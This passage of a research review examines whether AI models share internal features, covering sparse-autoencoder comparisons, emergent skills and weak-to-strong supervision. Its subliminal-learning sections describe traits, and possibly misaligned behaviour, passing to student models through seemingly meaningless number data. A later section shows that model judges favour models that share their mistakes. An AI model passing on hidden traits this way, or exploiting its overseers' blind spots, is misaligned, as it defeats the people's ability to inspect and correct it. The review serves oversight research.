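About 91% of each model's features (100 of 110) are unshared, but they lower the CKA score by only 0.0003. CKA squares each feature's variance, so a shared feature, which has 190 times the variance of an unshared one, counts 36,100 times as much. Even if a single unshared feature held all 5% of the variance now spread across 100, CKA would still be 0.97. Nearest-neighbor overlap would also stay high with the original 100 unshared features, because their small independent contributions add nearly the same amount to every distance.

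A few directions can similarly dominate real activations. In Koepke and colleagues' comparison of images and captions, three directions of variation accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA between language and vision models was 0.75 with those three directions alone and fell to 0.55 as the researchers added the rest. Agreement between models of the same kind of data barely changed, so the smaller directions contain consistent information that language and vision models organize differently.

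The test may also never activate rare features. If a feature is active on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,024 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no examples of it. One of the models could therefore lack a feature for an obscure proof technique without any effect on the score.

### Rare knowledge and the strongest models

Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words and found that neighbor overlap was lower for the less common ones. It fell roughly in line with 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency, as expected if models have noisier representations of words they have seen less often. If so, more training data should make rare content more similar across models. Consistent with this, overlap across 435 pairs of models tended to be higher when both had trained on a lot of text. But even the least common words in this test are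 far more common than specialist knowledge.

They also trained a dictionary for each model and recomputed the overlap using feature strengths instead of raw activations. The overlap usually rose, especially between language and vision models, which suggests that features capture much of what the models have in common. The overlap doesn't show what fraction of individual features match, because a few shared features can be enough to make two inputs neighbors in both models.

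None of these studies covers the most capable models, because they all need access to activations, which developers of closed models rarely give outsiders. Koepke and colleagues come closest. They test models stronger than Llama-3-70B, but measure only how well those models agree with vision models. Shi and colleagues study size trends only up to 30 billion parameters. The largest model in Bangachev and colleagues' study has 4 billion, and the paper notes that frontier models have more than a trillion. Outsiders can still compare closed models' answers, and those comparisons show that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

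## How much of a model's behaviour rests on unshared features

Two models could share most of their features and still rely heavily on the few they don't share. Premise 3 of the worry is that this reliance might be disproportionate, which a ratio makes measurable:

disproportion ratio = (unshared features' share of the damage) / (unshared features' share of the dictionary)

Researchers usually measure the damage from removing features as the rise in next-token loss (how badly the model predicts text). The ratio is the unshared features' share of that damage divided by their share of the dictionary. If they make up 10% of the dictionary and account for 30% of the damage, the ratio is 3, so they matter more than their number suggests. If they account for 2% of the damage, the ratio is 0.2.

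### Removing stable and unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing stable and unstable features in GPT-2. They set some of an SAE's features to zero, inserted the altered reconstruction into the network, and measured the change in explained variance and next-token loss. Because unstable features are active less often, they removed 4N unstable features for every N stable ones, choosing both groups at random and repeating the draw ten times. Based on each group's average frequency, the unstable group had about 1.6 times as many total activations as the stable group.

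Even so, removing the unstable features barely changed explained variance and raised the loss only modestly. Removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage. On average, then, an unstable feature did less than a quarter of the damage of a stable one. In this dictionary, 9.8% of features were unstable and 52.2% stable, so if damage simply adds up across features, the ratio for unstable features is below

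1 / (0.098 + 4 × 0.522) = 0.46

This limit holds even if the remaining 38% of features did no damage at all.

The content of the unstable features fits this result. A language model described the features, and 39% of its descriptions of unstable ones mentioned a substring, such as "wr" at the start of a word, compared with 11% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds of feature apart from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

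Unstable features aren't useless, though, as the drift towards less reproducible directions in the pooling experiment suggested.

### When removal exaggerates importance

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found what looks like the opposite. They removed features one at a time from TopK dictionaries of ten models and ranked them by how much damage each removal caused. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no match in a dictionary trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Four other models gave similar results.

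The cause was massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. They make those tokens attract attention largely regardless of the text. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, massive activations put 70% to 99.9% of all variance along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct this component with one feature that points along the direction, or with several that point only partly along it and whose other components cancel out. SAEs trained with different seeds learn different sets of these features.

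A two-dimensional example shows why removing one such feature does so much damage. Suppose the activation is (28, 0), and the dictionary builds it from two features, each with strength 50:

50 × (0.28, 0.96) + 50 × (0.28, −0.96) = (28, 0)

Removing both features leaves (0, 0), an error of 28. Removing only one leaves (14, 48) or (14, −48), an error of 50, because the model receives a large sideways component that was never in its activations.

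Delisle and Tan call these partly aligned features "tiles". Tiles made up about 1% of the features in use, but their share of the total damage was 2 to 66 times their share of the features, a disproportion ratio of up to 66. Almost none of them recurred across seeds.

Most of the apparent dependence on unshared features is an artefact of removing features one at a time. In four of the models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of the top 50 features' contributions that was perpendicular to the main direction, and this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage. Adding up the features' individual effects also overstates their combined effect. In GPT-2, the separate effects of the top 50 features sum to 4.83 nats (the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms), but removing 455 partly aligned features at once, which should include most of those 50, raised the loss by only 2.39 nats.

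The researchers corrected for this by removing the main direction from the activations before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In every model, the ten most important features were then 1.4 to 2 times as likely to have a match as the average feature. Leaving partly aligned features out of the ranking worked about as well and required no retraining.

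An L1 penalty also helps because it favors the single aligned feature, which in the example would need a strength of only 28, while the pair needs a total of 100. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of top features with a match rose from 6% to 95%, and reconstruction hardly changed.

High damage was also a poor guide to which features control a particular behavior. The researchers tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five of its top 50 features. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With the partly aligned features left out, it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively.

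The result also depends on what replaces a feature's values. When Delisle and Tan replaced a GPT-2 feature's active values with other typical values instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 features had a match even without the correction. In Pythia-1.4B, the figure was still only 27.5%. A disproportion ratio therefore means little unless the reader knows which removal method produced it.

It isn't clear why Gerasimov and colleagues did not see the same effect in GPT-2. They removed random groups of unstable features, in which tiles may have been a small minority, and their dictionaries were wider and trained on different text. But after the correction, the features that matter most for average predictions tend to be reproducible in both studies.

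### From two dictionaries to two networks

Both studies changed only the dictionary seed. A feature that appears with some seeds but not others may be one of several ways to describe a subspace that every run finds, so we can infer little from its weak effect about features that one network has and another lacks.

The evidence on separate networks is indirect. Ognev and colleagues trained a common dictionary for four models, and it recovered almost as much of the prediction loss as separate dictionaries did. Removing GPT-2 neurons without counterparts in other networks had a minimal effect, though this experiment still needs replication. Both findings suggest a ratio below 1 for separate networks.

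A direct measurement would need several dictionaries per network. Researchers would first set aside the features that fail to recur across model A's dictionaries, then remove any remaining features with no counterpart in model B. They would also have to check that matched features have the same function, since Li found that many pairs don't. Using crosscoders would not avoid the problem of massive activations. When Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, only 3% to 4% of the 50 most important features recurred across seeds, compared with 83% to 93% after correcting for massive activations.

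### Why average loss misses rare skills

The larger problem is that all these tests measure damage as an average over ordinary text. Suppose a feature lets a model predict a token that it would otherwise almost certainly get wrong, and saves 5 nats of loss each time. This is a large gain, since it multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 148, for example from 0.5% to 74%. If the opportunity arises on one token in 100,000, the feature's effect on average loss is

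5 / 100,000 = 0.00005 nats

After Delisle and Tan excluded the partly aligned features from the ranking, the top 50 features in GPT-2 had an average effect of 0.013 nats each, 260 times as large. They also ranked features on only about 33,000 tokens. A sample of that size has a 72% chance of containing no opportunity to use the skill, and a sample would need a million tokens to contain ten on average.

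The ratio can be low even when the unshared features are valuable. In a hypothetical dictionary of 10,000 features, 100 are unshared and each of those provides one such skill. Removing all 100 raises average loss by 0.005 nats in total. If the other features account for 2 nats, the unshared ones make up 1% of the dictionary and about 0.25% of the increase in loss. The ratio is then about 0.25, even though the model has lost 100 skills. Removing four unstable features for every stable one doesn't solve this, because it adjusts for how often features are active but not for how much each use is worth.

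Dictionaries are also worst at finding rare features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data whose features varied in frequency. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the true features, while three other types recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives one reason. The same error in a feature's direction produces a smaller training update if the feature is rarer. If the i-th most common of K features has a frequency proportional to 1/i, the slowest direction takes at least K times as long to learn as the fastest.

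Rare features that appear in a dictionary also tend to recur less reliably than common ones. *Position* (2025), which argues that SAE research should prioritize consistency, found that this tendency strengthens as dictionaries grow. A rare skill that every model has could therefore look both unshared and unimportant.

Measuring accuracy on a specific task avoids the dilution. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) did this for tasks in which a model has to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. It set selected features linked to each task to zero and added back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that only these features changed. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, each time by more than the average drop for random feature sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features were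 active.

The study didn't sort its features by whether other models share them, but someone could use the method to do that. They would have to choose the skill in advance, which is hard if the concern is skills that nobody has noticed.

### What the dictionaries leave out

The disproportion ratio covers only what is in the dictionary. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the remainder in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. For each activation x, they split the SAE's error into two parts:

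x − SAE(x) = Bx + n

B is the matrix that best predicts the error from the activation, so Bx is the linearly predictable part of the error and n is the rest. (The equation leaves out a constant.) About half of the error was linearly predictable, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across the SAEs.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the linear part shrank as dictionaries got wider, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same size at a given sparsity. This suggests that the linear part contains features that a larger dictionary would learn. The nonlinear part may not consist of such features. If it were a sum of features at nearly right angles, its squared length should be easy to predict from the activation with a linear formula, but it was harder to predict than that of the linear part. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with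 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, so the nonlinear part could still contain some ordinary features.

Both parts of the SAE's error affect the model's behaviour. Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction separately, and each recovered next-token loss roughly in proportion to its size. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that the error is often among the most important contributors in studies that trace how a model produces a particular answer.

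Massive activations can also hide how much variance a dictionary misses. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but almost all of that variance lay along one dominant direction, which is easy to reconstruct. The dictionaries missed a third of the variance in the other directions, which together held about 0.11% of the total. Across Delisle and Tan's models, 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction was unexplained. The size of the discrepancy depends on how researchers prepare the activations. For the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries, the error outside the dominant direction was 2% to 5% higher than the overall error. For Qwen Scope, it was about 99 times as high as the overall error until Delisle and Tan filtered out the extreme activations.

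The errors are larger on some inputs than on others. Engels and colleagues found that large and small dictionaries mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike a model's training data take more features to describe and often have larger reconstruction errors. If a model uses its rarest knowledge on unusual inputs, dictionaries may be least complete where that knowledge would show up.

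Nobody has matched this missing material across models, so none of it counts as shared or unshared. It could be common to all models, and the linear part probably includes many rare but ordinary features. But even if the ratio is low for the features in a dictionary, it could be high for what the dictionary lacks.

### Subliminal learning

Another line of research starts from behaviour and doesn't need a dictionary. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had no apparent connection to owls. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way.

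Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model picked up the teacher's preference for owls only when both shared the same base model. If numbers encode this preference in one network but not in another, the link between the numbers and the preference must depend on something specific to the first network.

Their theoretical explanation relies on teacher and student starting from the same weights. In simplified form, let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with Δ is

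η ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any inputs, even lists of numbers, tends to move the student towards the teacher's weights, including those behind the preference. The argument fails if the two networks start from different weights, because the same change Δ would then do something else in the student.

Experiments on the mechanism also point to network-specific links. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. With the noise, the shift in preference was 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. Noise should have weakened the effect if the numbers carried the preference through meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. The researchers note that this doesn't prove meaningless structure is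 the only cause.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. A system prompt expressing a liking for some animal shifts the teacher along this direction, and the student learns a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the preference. The direction has an ordinary meaning, a liking for the animal, but adding it to the activations also changes the model's choice of numbers in ways specific to that model. In a comparison of Qwen and OLMo models, each model's directions helped it predict its own numbers, but OLMo's directions made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

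### Transfer between different networks

Later work weakened the claim that teacher and student must share a starting point. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) repeated the number experiment with many small Pythia and OLMo models that differed in known ways. It compared the students with controls trained on numbers from teachers without the preference. The table shows how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did and, for those successful runs only, the median increase over the matched control. "Data" means the order of the training text for Pythia and the collection of text for OLMo.

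| Teacher and student | Pythia: runs above all controls | Pythia: median increase (points) | OLMo: runs above all controls | OLMo: median increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initialization, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initialization, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Preferences can pass between models that don't share an initialization. In the Pythia models that differed in both respects, 5,010 runs beat every control, and chance alone would rarely have produced more than 586. Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo in 14% of runs. But the effect is much weaker between different networks, especially for Pythia, where the median increase fell from 35.3 points to 0.8. These results are consistent with a mixture of links that many networks share and stronger links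 that are specific to one network.

Some of the signal was very simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only the frequencies of the first numbers in the teacher's sequences. These still produced 40% to 92% of the same-model effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

Transfer was more even across models when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In a test with larger models and more model families, the preference passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names, even though the text contained none. In a version of this experiment that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding animal names sharply reduced transfer within one model and nearly eliminated it from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. So much of what passed between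 different networks in that setting was ordinary information about animals.

The strength of transfer is also an imperfect measure of how much two networks share. In the experiments with next-token probabilities, Pythia-160M transferred its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little from any of them. A symmetric measure of similarity can't explain that difference. In the number experiment, the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that made the students worse at predicting text.

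These results are good evidence that network-specific structure can affect behavior, but they concern preferences, mainly for animals, with smaller tests on trees and colors. A preference can depend on one direction, and its content is easy for people and other models to understand. In Blank and colleagues' account, the unshared part is the connection between that preference and the numbers. A skill such as finding a proof probably requires many features working together. None of these experiments tested whether such a skill could pass through unrelated data or whether it would depend on features that other networks lack.

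## Skills that one model has and another lacks

Abilities are easier to compare across models than features are, because a test score doesn't depend on a dictionary. If one model can do a task and another can't, the difference could come from a feature only the first model has, from how the models use features they share, or from luck in training.

### Skills that depend on the seed

Some skills appear suddenly as models get larger, and researchers call them emergent. Most studies of emergence train only one model per size, which hides the role of chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with hundreds of random seeds at each size. In one task, they trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

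At many sizes, the 200 runs fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained only one network per size would therefore see a sudden improvement at a size that depended partly on luck. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of error. Networks with a single layer were too small to handle the longer numbers in any run, even though they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on.

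For a more realistic test, the researchers randomly reset only the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models, because training a language model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much. They then trained the models further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or above. Random guessing gives 25%, so the runs near zero had failed to learn the answer format.

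All 80 runs started with the same lower layers, so the failed runs probably still had most of the relevant knowledge. The training losses of all the runs formed one smooth cluster, so average loss did not show that some runs lacked the skill.

### Does scale make these skills universal?

Larger models seem to learn simple skills more reliably. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was completing the second copy of a string that had already appeared in the prompt. All ten models learned to do this at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

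Fewer models learned the slightly harder skill of predicting "Mary" after text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Even at about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), models trained from most random seeds couldn't do this.

Zhao and colleagues' results are also mixed. With the same 10% mix, all 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored around or above the level of guessing, so the format failures disappeared. In a grammar task, networks had to turn statements into questions after training on examples that fitted both a rule based on sentence structure, which English follows, and a rule based only on word order. On sentences that distinguish the rules, networks with three layers scored about 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had consistently learned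 the word-order rule, so the larger networks still disagreed with one another.

So as models get larger, a given skill appears in more of the seeds, sometimes in all of them. But larger models may also be barely able to learn some harder skills, and those could vary by seed in the same way. These experiments stop at 1.5 billion parameters and mostly involve elementary skills, so we can't infer from them how much two frontier models would differ if only the seed changed.

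### What changes when a skill appears

Baherwani and colleagues also examined what a network learns at the moment it acquires a skill. An attention head's pattern is the set of weights that determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. The researchers took the first saved version of a model that had a skill and the version saved just before it. They ran the earlier version with the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later one, leaving everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement.

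For the string-copying task, one attention head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to find the token to copy. The earlier version of the model could already use this information once the heads attended to the right tokens. A network can therefore lack a skill because it doesn't route information correctly, even if it already represents that information.

This evidence is limited because the two versions were usually only 1,000 training steps apart, so they were bound to be similar, and because the researchers chose the heads whose changes helped on the same prompt. Synthetic tasks with known attention patterns provide a cleaner test. In one of them, networks made no progress in 10,000 steps when the inputs were long. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the correct pattern, learning began after about 100 steps. At least in that task, the main difficulty was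 finding the correct attention pattern.

### Why larger models learn rarer tasks

Differences between models of different sizes can go deeper. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from a standard formula for how a model's loss L depends on its number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. More data shrinks the last term but not A/N^α, so a small model may never reach a larger model's loss, however much data it is trained on. The formula may not hold for unlimited data, so Huang and colleagues treat this argument as motivation and look for the cause in a simpler setting.

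They trained networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, each with its own set of features. A network of width N has room for N features in total. They prove that the best network keeps the N features with the highest utility:

utility = (how often the task occurs) × (how much the feature contributes to the task)

Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the data and a rare one 1%, and the utility of each task's j-th feature is the task's share of the data divided by j². The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.01. The common task's ninth feature has a utility of 0.99/81, or 0.0122, and its tenth has 0.99/100, or 0.0099. A network of width 9 will therefore learn only features of the common task, and a network needs a width of at least 10 to learn anything about the rare one.

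A second obstacle is that training on common tasks can overwrite what a network has learned about rare ones. To isolate this effect, the researchers withheld the rare task for many steps and then presented all the missed examples at once, keeping the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something from each batch of rare examples but lost it before the next, while wider networks retained enough to build on.

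The same pattern appeared in OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The researchers added two invented tasks to ordinary training text, both using a set of 100 arbitrary tokens. One task was comparing two tokens according to a hidden ordering, and the other was modular addition. The tasks appeared at different frequencies, the lowest being about one example in every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and they did well on examples they hadn't seen, so they hadn't just memorized answers.

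In these experiments, models that differed in skill also differed in their features. The feature for the comparison task was a direction that ordered the tokens, and the features for addition were waves like those in the clock networks. Larger models represented these features better, and models that had them tended to do well on the corresponding task.

This is direct evidence for part of premise 3, since the extra skills of the larger models came with features that the smaller ones represented poorly or not at all. But the models learned tasks roughly in order of frequency, so two large models trained on the same data should learn many of the same rare tasks. A smaller supervisor could also learn a missing task if its training included more examples, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be more efficient than building a larger model. They tested only two invented language tasks, and they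 don't claim that retention is the only reason larger models learn more.

### How far the solved tasks of two models overlap

Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, found that stronger models fail some tasks that weaker ones pass, so models do not differ mainly in how far they have got down a common list of tasks. The benchmark contains 223 tasks from professional work that require a model to notice what kind of problem it faces. For example, a buyer may offer to acquire a company but allow only 48 hours for a reply. A good answer recognizes that the deadline is evidence of what the buyer thinks the company is worth. To pass a task, a model must meet all of its mandatory criteria, usually five.

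The two best of 16 models were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both of which now have successors. Claude passed 61 tasks and GPT passed 47. At least one of them passed 82 tasks and both passed 26, so the overlap was 26/82, or 31.7%. If Claude had passed every task that GPT did, the overlap would have been 47/61, or 77%. Among the top eight models, the average overlap between pairs was 29.3%, and 44 tasks were passed by only one of the eight.

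Some of this is noise, because a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Maloo ran each model three times and kept the run with the best total. Total scores usually varied by only 1 to 3 percentage points, but a stable total doesn't mean that a model passes the same tasks each time. Imagine a model with a 48% chance of passing each of 112 tasks and no chance on the others. It would pass about 54 tasks per run, which is the average of Claude's and GPT's totals. The expected overlap between two of its runs would be about

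0.48 / (2 − 0.48) = 32%

The model's best and worst scores out of three runs would typically differ by 3 to 4 points, only slightly more than Maloo observed. So randomness alone could produce a 32% overlap between two runs of one model.

This is an extreme case, since real models probably pass some tasks reliably. The differences between Claude and GPT also followed a pattern. Claude passed half of the tasks about advisers whose interests conflict with their client's, while GPT passed almost none. GPT did much better on consulting and strategy. Some of these categories are small, though, and patterns are easy to find after the fact. The right baseline would be the overlap between repeated runs of the same model, for the same reason that comparisons of dictionaries need a second dictionary of the same network.

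Even a repeatable difference in scores might not reflect a difference in knowledge. A version listed as GPT-5.4 xHigh, presumably the same model with a higher reasoning setting, passed only 28 tasks. Maloo also reports that models can explain the relevant concepts when asked directly and fail only to apply them unprompted. If so, the models differ in when they use a concept, and both may have a feature for it. Running the tasks with hints would test this, but Maloo didn't do that.

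### Similar mistakes

Comparing mistakes gives a different picture from comparing successes. Two models with 90% accuracy will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so a raw agreement rate makes accurate models look similar. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). For multiple-choice questions, it is

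κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs = average over questions of Σᵢ p₁(i) p₂(i)

c_exp = p̄₁ p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

Here p₁(i) and p₂(i) are the probabilities that the two models give to option i. Their average probabilities for the correct option are p̄₁ and p̄₂, and n is the number of options. The observed agreement c_obs is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each chose according to its probabilities. The expected agreement c_exp is the chance that two independent models with the same accuracies as these two would pick the same option if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

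For example, if two models each assign the right option a probability of 70% on average and every question has four options, then c_exp = 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If c_obs is 0.76, CAPA is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. Unlike simpler measures, CAPA doesn't count different wrong answers as agreement.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with models from other developers in its group, using two sets of difficult questions. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for this step. Question difficulty did not explain the trend. One alternative measure of similarity, based on the distance between the models' probability distributions, showed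 no clear trend.

Errors in the answer key may contribute too. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining "mistakes" could be questions where they are right and the key is wrong, and strong models would tend to give the same answers to those.

The trend doesn't contradict the KWBench result. Claude and GPT both passed 26 tasks, and there were about 141 that neither passed, so they had the same result on 75% of tasks. Independent models with their pass rates would agree on 63%. Adjusting for chance in the same way, but recording only passes and failures, gives

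(0.749 − 0.631) / (1 − 0.631) = 0.32

The two models were thus clearly more alike than would be expected by chance, even though fewer than a third of the tasks passed by either model were passed by both. Neither result can identify features. Models could make the same mistakes because they share features or because their training data contained the same misconceptions.

Similar mistakes can weaken supervision even if models share all their features, because a model is likely to miss errors that it would also make. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

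### What a student gains from a weaker supervisor

A student model might learn more from a supervisor whose strengths differ from its own. Goel and colleagues tested this in the weak-to-strong setup, using four weak models of about 1 to 3 billion parameters, three strong models of 7 to 9 billion, and 15 language tasks. For every pair, they measured how similar the supervisor and student were before training and how much the student then improved.

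Similarity and improvement had a correlation of −0.85, so students tended to improve more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. After controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation was only −0.35. Similarity also varied little between pairs of models on the same task. The result is therefore weak evidence that choosing a less similar supervisor for a given task would help. The researchers also left out three weaker supervisors, some of whose labels made the student worse.

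The strong models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the supervisor's 79.2%. The same models reached 86.3% when trained on correct answers. Goel and colleagues used this second version as a ceiling model and divided the test questions by whether it and the supervisor were each right, to find out where the student's knowledge came from. The shares in the table were calculated from the average accuracies and are approximate.

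| Who was right | Share of questions | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and ceiling model | 76% | 97% |
| Only the ceiling model | 10% | 71.9% |
| Only the supervisor | 3% | 42.2% |
| Neither | 11% | 12% |

The 71.9% is good evidence that imperfect supervision can bring out abilities the supervisor lacks, which counts against a strict version of step 4. But as with Burns and colleagues' students, we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the supervisor also had the relevant features.

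Goel and colleagues interpret the 42.2% as complementary knowledge passing from the supervisor to the student, since even the ceiling model got these questions wrong. Variation between training runs is a simpler explanation for at least part of it, because every question had only two possible answers and any change from a wrong answer produces a right one. Retraining a model on a different random half of the data changed about 11% of its predictions, only slightly less than the share of questions on which the supervisor and the ceiling model disagreed (about 13%).

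Suppose retraining the ceiling model changed 11% of its answers but left its accuracy at 86.3%. Half of the changes, or 5.5% of all questions, would have to turn wrong answers into right ones. The model was wrong on 13.7% of questions, so the retrained copy would correct

5.5 / 13.7 = 40%

of its errors without learning anything from a supervisor. This may overstate the noise, because the 11% covers weak and strong models together and the strong ones may be more stable. But it is close enough to 42.2% that the figure alone can't establish a transfer of knowledge.

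Goel and colleagues point out that much of the 12% accuracy on questions that both models got wrong could be due to random changes, and conclude that complementary knowledge explains much of the accuracy above that level on other questions. But 12% is probably too low a baseline for the questions that only the supervisor got right. Questions that both models miss are likely to be harder, and a student that has learned some of the supervisor's habits will tend to repeat the supervisor's mistakes on them. A better control would be to train a second ceiling model on a different half of the data and score it on the same questions used to calculate the 42.2% figure.

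Some transfer probably occurred. On the training questions, where the student saw the supervisor's labels, it correctly answered 59% of those that only the supervisor got right and 56% of those that only the ceiling model got right. On new questions, its answers agreed much more with the ceiling model's. The student learned many individual labels but mostly generalized in its own way.

The 89.2% of questions that at least one of the two models got right isn't a firm upper limit on what the student could learn, because two equally knowledgeable models with different random errors would also get more questions right between them than either does alone. A student would need some way of telling which model to believe.

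### Elicitation when the student knows roughly where to look

Awano and Suzuki's theory describes how elicitation could work without any complementary knowledge. It assumes that the strong model already has a particular subspace. Given that subspace, the number of examples the model needs to find the right direction grows roughly as s^(3/2), where s is the subspace's dimension, and doesn't depend on d, the dimension of the whole space.

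By comparison, their method for training the weak model needs roughly

d^(p/2) · s^((p−2)/2)

examples, where p is a measure of how hard the direction is to detect. With d = 1,024, s = 128 and p = 4, the formulas give about 1,400 examples for the strong model and 130 million for the weak one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In a simulation with these settings, many of the strong model's neurons came close to the right direction within 10,000 steps. The strong model also kept its features for a second task. When it trained on correct answers with inputs from the whole space, it hadn't finished learning after 20 million steps, and the features for the second task had drifted towards the first.

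The strong student learns the task and keeps its other abilities, but this advantage comes largely from the assumptions. The student generates training inputs that lie almost entirely in the right subspace, so it must already be able to pick out the relevant part of its knowledge. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the student will outperform its supervisor on the supervisor's own task, because the supervisor's errors limit how accurately the student can learn the direction.

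The theory shows how a model can lack a skill but have the knowledge behind it. Before training, the strong model can't do the task, although its subspace already contains the necessary direction. Whether it already has the feature depends on whether a feature is defined as a specific direction that the network uses. A dictionary might describe the subspace with different entries before and after training, or with the same ones.

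### Different skills, shared features

Small differences in how reliably two models use the same features can also look like a difference in skills. Suppose a KWBench task has five mandatory criteria and a model meets each one independently with probability q, so it passes with probability q⁵. Claude's pass rate of 28% then corresponds to a q of 77.5%, and GPT's pass rate of 21% to a q of 73.3%. A gap of about four points per criterion would therefore be enough to explain the gap between their pass rates. The criteria in a real task aren't independent, but any skill that depends on several steps all succeeding will exaggerate small differences in reliability.

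Models can also share a skill but have different features, as with the clock networks that add equally well using different frequencies. Comparing skills therefore can't replace comparing features. To connect skills to features, researchers would need to start with a skill that one model repeatedly shows and another repeatedly lacks, then look for the relevant features in the second model.

If a hint, a few examples or a change to some attention patterns is enough to produce a missing skill, the model probably had most of the features for it already. This was the case for the Pythia models just before they learned to copy strings. But the smaller OLMo models represented the features for the rare tasks poorly or not at all, so they would have needed more training on those tasks before such small changes could elicit much.

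## Whether people can label the features that models do not share

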